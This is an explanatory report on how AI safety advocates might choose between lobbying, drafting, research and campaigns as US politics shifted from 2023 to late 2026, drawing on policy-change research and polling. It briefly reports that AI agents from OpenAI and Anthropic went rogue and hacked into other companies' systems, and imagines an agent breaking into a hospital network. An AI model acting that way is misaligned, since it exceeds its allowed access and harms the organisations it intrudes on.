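# Choosing AI safety policy strategies when politics changes

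## What is being chosen, and how has the politics of AI shifted?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, agencies, standards and agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. Non-profits, academics, philanthropic funders and some AI company staff press governments to adopt such policy. None of them can pay for everything that might work, so they must choose between, for example, another lobbyist in Washington and another team of researchers. A choice that made sense under one government may be a poor one under the next, and American AI politics reversed direction twice between 2023 and December 2026.

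### One law, from briefing to lower risk

Suppose a small organisation wants a law that makes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, report serious safety incidents to a government agency. Two of its staff brief the aides of a congressional committee. The aides write a reporting duty into a bill, Congress passes it and the president signs it. Companies then report failures they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The agency spots the same fault at three companies and warns the rest, and engineers fix it before it does real damage.

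That stated chain of steps, from an activity to a policy and from the policy to lower risk, is the organisation's *theory of change*. Writing it down shows where it can fail. The aides may listen and do nothing. Congress may pass the law but give the agency no money, in which case nobody reads the reports and the risk stays the same. An organisation whose theory of change ends when the president signs the law would count that outcome as a success.

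The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the effort. To use invented figures, suppose the reporting duty had a 20% chance of becoming law anyway, because a senator already wanted one, and the briefings raise the chance to 23%. The organisation has then added only three percentage points, even if the law passes. *Marginal value* is the expected difference made by one more unit of money or staff, given what others already do. A third person giving briefings might add half a point, while an engineer on the same salary, who can tell the aides which incidents are worth reporting, might add two. One more briefing can add almost nothing even if the briefings as a whole are indispensable.

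So far the organisation has followed an *inside strategy*, seeking influence through direct access to officials or from within AI companies. An *outside strategy* applies public pressure through campaigns, protest and elections. Here it might mean advertising in the committee chair's home state until enough constituents call to complain. How well that works depends on *salience*, which is how much weight people give an issue relative to other issues, regardless of which side they take. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. These answers show which side people take but not how salient the issue is to them, since a voter can agree with both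 statements and still vote on the price of groceries.

### Where the money and the hours can go

Companies brief officials on a larger scale than most advocates can. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to *The AI midterms have already begun*, from the newsletter Transformer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier.

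Drafting policy means supplying text that a legislator can introduce when the opportunity arises. It is most useful when nobody else has a draft ready. By contrast, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress put forward a range of competing proposals within a few weeks in autumn 2026.

Researchers produce technical evidence by testing what AI systems can do or measuring how fast they improve, which gives officials something firmer than opinion to act on. Public campaigns try to shift opinion or make existing opinion visible, and money can buy some of that visibility. Transformer found that Build American AI, an industry-aligned group, promoted a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to collect it.

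Election spending runs largely through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known in AI is Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a fundraising operation for AI safety, Transformer reported in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

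The last use is building alliances with people whose main concern is something else. Transformer reported that some safety advocates were looking to the Pope in December 2025. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, urges people who work on AI to join economic populist movements and to present the industry as an opponent of the working public.

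### Who opposes new rules, and why

People oppose AI regulation for several reasons, which differ enough that no single concession would address them all. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) covers most of them. Some opponents fear losing the benefits of AI. Vice President JD Vance argued in February 2025 that restricting AI development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Another reason is rivalry with China, which intensified in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and Nvidia's shares fell by a record amount. Some Republicans also suspect that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy non-profit of promoting standards that matched what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender.

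Compliance costs are another concern, especially for smaller firms. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act could kill the company. Free-market think tanks make a more general case for lighter regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, supports light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

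Money explains only some of these objections. Careful drafting could meet Cruz's complaint, because the reporting law in the example above need not address race or gender. The argument about China is harder to meet, because it applies to any rule that slows American companies down.

Supporters of oversight also disagree among themselves. Some care mainly about catastrophe, others about corporate power, jobs or children, and many local campaigners about a data centre (a warehouse of computers for training and running AI) planned nearby. The companies do not fit on either side. Anthropic trains frontier models and funds candidates who want to regulate them. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future and, with Anna Brockman, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with President Donald Trump, as The Straits Times noted.

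### 2023 to 2025: early success and reversal

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments that had barely discussed AI risk were making policy on it. Small circles of officials, researchers and company executives did most of this policymaking. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading developers. The G7 group of rich democracies then wrote a code of conduct for AI developers. According to the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, whom Kraus quotes, the code drew heavily on those commitments. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

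Political support for AI safety reached its high point in the autumn of 2023. On October 30 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. On November 1 and 2 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States announced its own safety institute the same week.

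Advocates with good access had achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, but the gains were fragile. Biden's order needed no vote in Congress, so a president could issue or cancel it quickly, and the declaration was not binding. In a discussion published as *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated that the first opening in Congress lasted about six months.

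Support for AI regulation among European governments had begun to weaken by late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and argued for self-regulation. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the act to such models. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout, but as Kraus points out, the difference was that France now had Mistral, a company developing these models.

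Days after Trump won the presidency in November 2024, Transformer wrote that he would probably repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It was unclear what would replace the order, because some of Trump's advisers firmly opposed regulation while others, especially Elon Musk, were very worried about AI. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Three weeks later, the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. Kraus observes that the G7 leaders'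 statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety".

Opponents of regulation did not win everything in 2025, and several American states kept passing AI laws. That summer, Congress came close to blocking most such laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that its author, on hearing that two key senators had struck a deal, wrote that the AI safety movement kept losing every major fight. Less than 24 hours later, one of the senators pulled out and the proposal failed.

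### 2026: the turn back towards oversight

By September 2026 the pressure had reversed. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. The leaders of all the major AI companies were asking for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes this reply and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

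Two weeks after that reply, on September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with them. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, to build internal controls, and to try to ensure that their systems do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways. The Straits Times reported that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

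Basu's description is the more accurate one. The accord is voluntary, and Vance used its launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). But the administration, which had arrived in office treating safety talk as an obstacle, was now asking companies for outside audits and had assigned officials to follow up. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned one of its members to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin. In Congress, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House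 committee that handles most technology bills, said he would support a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

The morning after the November 3 midterm elections, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. The Democratic caucus, which includes two independents, did end up with 56 senators after Mary Peltola won in Alaska (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). By December 4, the Democrats had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, after winning a recount in Minnesota by 317 votes (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026), so the Democrats will finish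 with between 260 and 262. No party has had a larger House majority since the 1990 election (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026).

People disagree about how much AI contributed to this result. Hashim thinks it did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' wins at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that few people voted on AI alone, but that it was connected to issues they did vote on, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. This third explanation seems the likeliest, and it would explain why a party could win heavily among voters worried about AI without agreeing on what to do about it.

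The accord gained deadlines on December 3, exactly a month after the election, when Clayton's task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance, according to White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which an auditor must finish any work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadlines by forming a safety team, signing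 a contract with an auditor and publishing a timetable, even if no audit had been finished.

### What the new Congress can and cannot do

The Democrats have large majorities but still need four Republican senators to pass most bills, because the Senate's filibuster rule lets a minority block them unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The Democrats could abolish the rule by simple majority, but Chuck Schumer, who kept the party's Senate leadership on December 1, has not committed to doing so. Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects the rule to survive.

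The presidential veto is a higher barrier than the filibuster, and abolishing the filibuster would not remove it. Trump can veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the December 4 count, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives. (Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, gives 31 for the House, from an earlier estimate of 259 Democratic seats.) For most purposes, then, a federal AI law passed before Trump's term ends in January 2029 has to be one he will sign. Londono concludes that only light-touch legislation has a chance, a conclusion that suits Cato. That may be right, but Trump's swing in September 2026 is a reason to be careful about predicting what he would refuse.

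Congress can use some of its powers without the president's signature. Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas from January, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs programme at George Washington University, told Stevenson that investigations would be the majority's most immediate effect, because there was little room for bipartisan legislation. An organisation that had planned to work by getting a law passed might get further in 2027 by helping committee staff write questions for AI executives.

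Another constraint is that Democrats may not agree on AI. They won in places as different as Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and Irwin and colleagues expect the party to fracture over the issue. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that politicians of every kind now promise to be tough on AI, and that it is an open question which of their policies voters will care about.

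State governments offer another route, unless a federal law overrides theirs. In November, voters passed more than 30 local and state ballot measures restricting data centres. Later that month, California officials proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

### Four shifts that move separately

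At least four things were changing in these years, on different schedules, though accounts often describe a single swing away from safety and back. A strategy can depend on one of these changes without its authors noticing.

Officeholders change on dates known in advance, and the effect on policy can be immediate. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

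Voters' priorities change less predictably and are harder to measure. The polls of September 2026 showed that most Americans were worried about AI, but not that it mattered more to them than other issues. The ballot measures are better evidence of how much voters cared, since people turned out and voted on them. But those measures were about data centres, and a household angry about its electricity bill may have no view on model audits. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Hendrix that people were calling it "the affordability election".

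AI has only become more capable, and no election will reverse the progress that AI agents made between 2023 and 2026. New evidence of progress also keeps arriving. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year.

AI companies have gone back and forth on regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that they spent 2023 insisting that they were worried about safety and in favour of regulation, then later recast it as a barrier to innovation. In September 2026 their leaders again asked for federal law. Such public requests are easy to make, and a company can ask for a law in general while its lobbyists oppose a particular bill. Support for a named bill would therefore be stronger evidence that the companies had changed their minds.

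France in 2023 and the White House in September 2026 show why the distinction matters. Both governments changed course without a change of president, so advocates watching only the electoral calendar would have missed it. The French change has a fairly clear cause in a new national company with something to lose. The cause of the American change is less clear because, by the time Trump signed the accord, AI agents had broken into real companies, the polls were bad, the midterms were five weeks away and the executives were asking for rules. Any of these might have been enough, and the public record does not show which of them caused the change.

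## What makes policy change, and how much of it can advocates cause?

Several pressures coincided before the September 2026 accord, which is how the political scientist John Kingdon thought large policy changes usually come about. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon did 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport, asking what occupied them and why. Advocates got the term "policy windows" from the resulting book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

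### When the streams meet

Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice some conditions and ignore others, until a statistic, a disaster or many complaints persuade them that government should act. In the proposal stream, specialists write, criticise and rework ideas for years, often without a particular crisis in mind. An idea survives if it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on it. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and the balance among organised groups.

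A *policy window* is a short period in which a proposal can pass that could not pass before or after. Kingdon argues that a window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, and that someone must then use it to advance a proposal. For example, engineers and lawyers might draft the incident-reporting law from the previous section in a quiet year. Then an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, and officials want to know how many similar failures companies have not disclosed. If the committee chair is willing and the president does not object, the draft could become law within weeks. If there is no draft, the chair will use whatever other proposal is available. If the chair is unwilling, the incident will lead to a hearing and some headlines, but no law.

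Windows also close, and Kingdon listed several reasons. The people involved may feel they have dealt with the problem, or a first attempt may fail and leave nobody willing to spend more time on it. News coverage may shift to other events, a key official may leave, or there may have been no usable proposal. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a new Congress starts or a law expires, while disasters open others unpredictably.

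This means advocates do most of their work before a policy window opens, when it will seem to achieve nothing, and then work very fast once it does. Pressing for a vote between windows mostly gets officials used to an idea. Kingdon called this "softening up" and considered it necessary, but a funder who counts laws passed would consider it a failure.

### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology. They argue that Congress cannot follow every subject closely, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of officials, companies and experts, who tend to share both an interest in the subject and a favourable view of it. Such a group can withstand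 ordinary complaints, but it loses control when outsiders change how people see the subject and take their case somewhere the group does not dominate, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. New participants then attract others, which drives further change.

Civil nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s one agency and one congressional committee ran American nuclear policy, and most people associated the technology with progress and cheap electricity. In the late 1960s critics inside and outside the field began to raise safety questions, which courts, state regulators and other committees took up. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977, and the industry never recovered its earlier freedom.

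Kingdon would advise an advocate to have a policy text ready. Baumgartner and Jones's work points more towards changing how people see the subject and who gets to decide on it, because lobbying the existing group of insiders yields little while that group holds together. Their work also suggests that the details matter when change does come, because rules written during a burst of attention may stay in place for decades.

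Both accounts are easier to apply to past policy changes than to future ones. Once a law has passed, it is easy to find a window that explains it, but it is hard to tell whether a campaign that has achieved nothing for five years is building pressure or failing. Advocates would like to know how often their efforts produce any change at all.

### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

The largest study of this question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. The team drew a random sample of lobbyists from federal records, weighted towards the more active ones, and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, most of which the press barely covered. Earlier researchers had tended to pick famous fights, which overstates how often lobbying gets results. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists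 and officials, worked out who was on each side, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, across the change of president from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush.

On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. Where it did change, the change was usually substantial, which fits the pattern of long stability and sudden movement. Resources such as money and staff explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more to campaigns won only about half the time, while the side with more senior officials as allies won more than three-quarters of the time. Some of that second result may be because officials like to join a side that is already winning.

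Defenders of existing policy had the clearest advantage. A new law has to get through committees, two chambers and a president, and its opponents need to block it at only one of those stages. Raising doubts is often enough, because legislators with little time will put off anything that looks complicated.

Money may still matter despite this finding. Large companies and poorer groups often fought on the same side, so the two sides' resources partly cancelled out. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests that the wealthy may have won, and a company that likes the current law can spend heavily to keep it unchanged. The sample also left out every issue that nobody could afford to lobby on.

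Later research supports the defenders' advantage and complicates the finding on money. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay estimated that it took about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang found that lobbying spending only very slightly changed an energy bill's chance of passing in the 2007–08 Congress. The average return to the companies was still over 130%, because so much money depended on the result. A tiny shift in probability can therefore be worth paying for, even though a study of 98 issues could hardly detect it.

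AI safety advocates sometimes try to change existing policy and sometimes defend it. The United States has had no general law on frontier AI, so people who want one must overcome the defenders' advantage. Advocates are the defenders in fights over *preemption*, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same matter, because the states already have rules and the industry wants to remove them. The attempt to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025 collapsed when one senator withdrew. A second attempt that autumn, through the annual defence bill, also failed (Leicht 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). Evidence from the 98 issues suggests that advocates won because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, rather than because they had grown stronger.

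### Why broad agreement had so little effect

By 2025 most Americans already agreed with the advocates about rules for AI safety and data security, but Congress passed no such rules. In a Gallup poll that year, 80% wanted the government to keep these rules even if AI developed more slowly, according to The Up and Up, a publication about young Americans. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned about the growing use of AI in a June 2025 Pew Research Center poll, according to Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025).

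Broad public support often fails to produce a law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Other researchers dispute their further conclusion that the wealthy get their way instead, but the 43% figure doesn't depend on that conclusion.

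Gallup's question measured whether people agreed, not how much the issue mattered to them, and politicians have little to fear from agreement that changes few votes. If 1.6 million of a senator's two million voters want AI rules, but only 20,000 of them would change their vote over it, the senator can ignore the other 1,580,000 without losing their votes. Meanwhile, a company that expects to lose money from the bill will notice every amendment. The senator also has limited time and can't tell which bill to support from voters' agreement with "rules for AI safety".

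Some people doubted that AI was as low a priority as the polls implied. Early in 2026 Leicht noted that advances in computing still ranked near the bottom of the public's concerns, but argued that voters would encounter AI through other issues, such as jobs, inequality or the power of technology billionaires. This largely happened later in the year, although the issue that brought AI into the campaign was electricity bills.

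### How much AI counted in November 2026

Opposition to data centres rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% by the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In the NBC News exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (23% crucial, 33% major). AI was marginal in earlier lists of concerns, so this looks like a very large rise in salience.

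Some of the rise is real, but its size depends heavily on the survey question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of the surveys, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports another, by the Republican firm Cygnal.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
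| NBC News | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, asked first whether there was any influence | Data centres influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, which would be a reason to discount it if it were the only evidence, but its most useful part is an experiment on question wording. The pollsters asked a random half of their sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. They first gave the other half a chance to say there had been no influence, which reduced the share who reported any influence from 57% to 33%. NBC's 56% came from a question more like the first, so it probably overstates how many votes the issue of AI influenced.

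Other issues also ranked well above AI in NBC's poll. Corruption in government was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war with Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose their top five issues. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 60%, followed by jobs and the economy at 39% and healthcare at 34%.

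The case for calling it a data centre election rests on the trend. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that although only 3% named data centres as the country's most important issue in an October NBC poll, practically nobody would have done so in 2024. Anger about data centres also fed anger about prices. This suggests that AI made some difference, but it doesn't show that voters would reward a law on frontier models, because in Lundry's account of the TrueDot survey the leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI.

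Local ballot measures support the same conclusion. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of the 47 measures Lundry tracked. It averaged 79% of the vote on specific projects, but 51% on five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on big developments. Five small-town votes are weak evidence, but they should worry anyone hoping to turn this opposition into support for audits and reporting duties, which are also procedures.

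Politicians have responded to the mood anyway. Mentions of technology on X by 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026, according to research for Reset Tech, a non-profit that favours regulation. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the candidates' press releases concentrated on data centres and on banning phones in schools. Advocates for frontier safety rules had gained a larger audience, but most of it was interested in other issues.

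### Pass it quietly or raise the issue first

Advocates can make use of low salience. *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias, 2021), which gave this approach a name, argued that the parties still cooperate a good deal on subjects the public is not watching. When a president takes a loud position, members of the other party gain by opposing it, and compromise starts to look like betrayal. Legislators don't face that pressure on obscure subjects. In December 2020, for example, Congress passed a huge year-end spending package that ordered an 85% cut in a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, and Trump signed it. At the time, the parties could publicly agree on almost nothing about climate change.

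On this view, AI safety advocates should put modest provisions into must-pass bills and avoid publicity until the president has signed them. Expert advice also counts for more at this stage, because no candidate has yet turned the subject into a slogan. There is some reason to fear what happens once one does, since Schneier on Security observes that one party's actions on AI can dictate the other's position.

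Obscurity also helps opponents. The people most likely to read page 900 of a spending bill are lobbyists for the companies it affects. Most of the 98 issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' study were obscure, and most of them led to no policy change. The 2025 attempts at preemption used must-pass bills this way, and Leicht concludes from the defence bill that a single influential legislator can easily block a last-minute addition. The quiet route suits a provision that puts little burden on any powerful group, such as money for a testing laboratory, but a duty that could delay a company's most valuable product will soon attract attention.

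Raising salience first is meant to deal with that resistance. If enough voters care, legislators who would have been content to wait will be embarrassed to do nothing and will need something to vote for. Leicht considers their willingness to wait the greatest barrier to an AI law. But a Congress under pressure to act may not pass anything useful. Leicht expects the bargaining to produce measures on whatever angers voters most, and advises advocates to build safety provisions into those measures, because negotiators will drop a separate frontier policy when it gets in the way of a deal. A child safety law, for instance, could require companies to test models for deception and flattery as well as check users' ages.

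The evidence on polarisation is mixed so far. In the CBS News exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, a wide gap but a majority in both parties. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a panel covered by Mills that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike on the local measures. Elected officials were further apart. Candidates also had less to gain from the issue than its popularity suggested. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, which left voters with little difference between the candidates on the issue.

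By late 2026 advocates could no longer choose to keep AI as a whole obscure. Rogue agents and electricity prices had made it prominent regardless of what any campaign did. They could still choose for individual provisions. Something cheap and technical is probably safer without publicity, while a rule that companies will fight needs voters behind it, with the risk that those voters want a different rule. (How to run a public campaign is the subject of a later section.)

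### September 2026: a window that stayed shut

In the second week of September, a policy window seemed to be opening. AI agents had hacked into outside systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then said publicly that they feared their own products threatened humanity. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

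*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how, within days, the warnings revived older bills and produced new alliances. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their plan for federal testing of advanced models. Solender compared the moment with earlier crises that had led to bipartisan laws, including the 2022 gun safety act. Congress passed that act about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, so a crisis can lead to a law within weeks.

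It was not enough this time. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves, and signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess. Trump called the danger a hoax. By September 15 no bill had a critical mass of support and neither party had settled on a plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released the text. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, was outside the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Several Republican senators said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

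On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". The Republican John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill would have required a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, as Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*. News From The States judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that by the end of the month the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. On September 29, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the committee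 chair, told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Kingdon's streams describe this failure well. The problem was very vivid. Advocates and legislators had plenty of proposals, but the key senators had not agreed on any of them. In the politics stream, the president and the Speaker were opposed, the recess was close, and Democrats had reason to wait for a Congress they expected to control. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had reported the same reluctance over another federal AI bill, which House Democrats opposed partly to avoid giving Republicans a win before the midterms. Better drafting would probably not have saved any of these bills in September, because Johnson could keep them off the House floor and Trump could veto them.

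The episode is a weak test of Kingdon's theory, though. If most proposals fail over four years, almost any theory can predict that one will fail in three weeks. A law that passed despite Trump's open opposition would have been much more informative, because it would have been evidence against the theory.

Leicht's forecast deserves more credit, because it came months before the hacking incidents. Leicht predicted deadlock until the midterms, mainly because Democrats could get a better deal by waiting. The deadlock came, although Republican leaders and the president did more of the visible blocking than Leicht had expected. The September warnings did have an effect within weeks, but outside Congress. Trump signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies on the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill. That carries a risk, because in Kingdon's account a window can close when officials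 believe they have already dealt with the problem.

Leicht expects a brief window for AI legislation soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027, when few members will be content to have done nothing on AI. He expects it to close around the end of that year, as presidential candidates begin to need the issue for their own campaigns. Leicht also thinks Trump would probably sign a bipartisan bill, because a veto would embarrass Vance, a likely candidate. The surge in posts from possible Democratic candidates began well before the midterms, which suggests that the window, if it opens, could be shorter than Leicht expects.

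## How can the value of one more unit of effort be estimated?

Leicht expects Congress to have a brief window for AI legislation in 2027. An organisation that agrees, and can hire only one person before then, must choose between a lobbyist, a lawyer who can draft bills and a researcher. The usual way to compare them is to multiply a few guesses together. The answer will be rough, but people who disagree about the hire can see which guess they disagree about.

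### The terms of the estimate

For an effort to pass a law, the marginal value per dollar is:

(change in the chance of passing × risk removed per year × extra years in force − expected backlash) ÷ cost

*Risk removed per year* is how much the law, once in force, lowers the yearly probability of the harm it addresses. *Extra years in force* excludes any time the law would have been in force without the extra effort, since a bill that fails in 2027 may pass in 2029. *Expected backlash* is the probability that the effort provokes some harm, such as turning a party against the law, multiplied by the size of that harm.

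Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 million campaign raises the incident-reporting law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The law would cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and would operate for five extra years. The campaign would then reduce the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.01 × 0.0005 × 5, or 25 in a million. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the campaign annoys one party enough to lower the law's chance of passing by four points. That is an expected loss of 0.2 points, a fifth of the gain, which leaves a reduction of 20 in a million. If the chance of annoying the party were 25%, the expected benefit would be zero, and above 25% the campaign would do harm in expectation.

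The organisation knows what one more employee would cost but has to estimate the benefit. Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 lobbying fights gives it a rough starting point for the chance that a policy changes, but not for how much one more employee would affect that chance.

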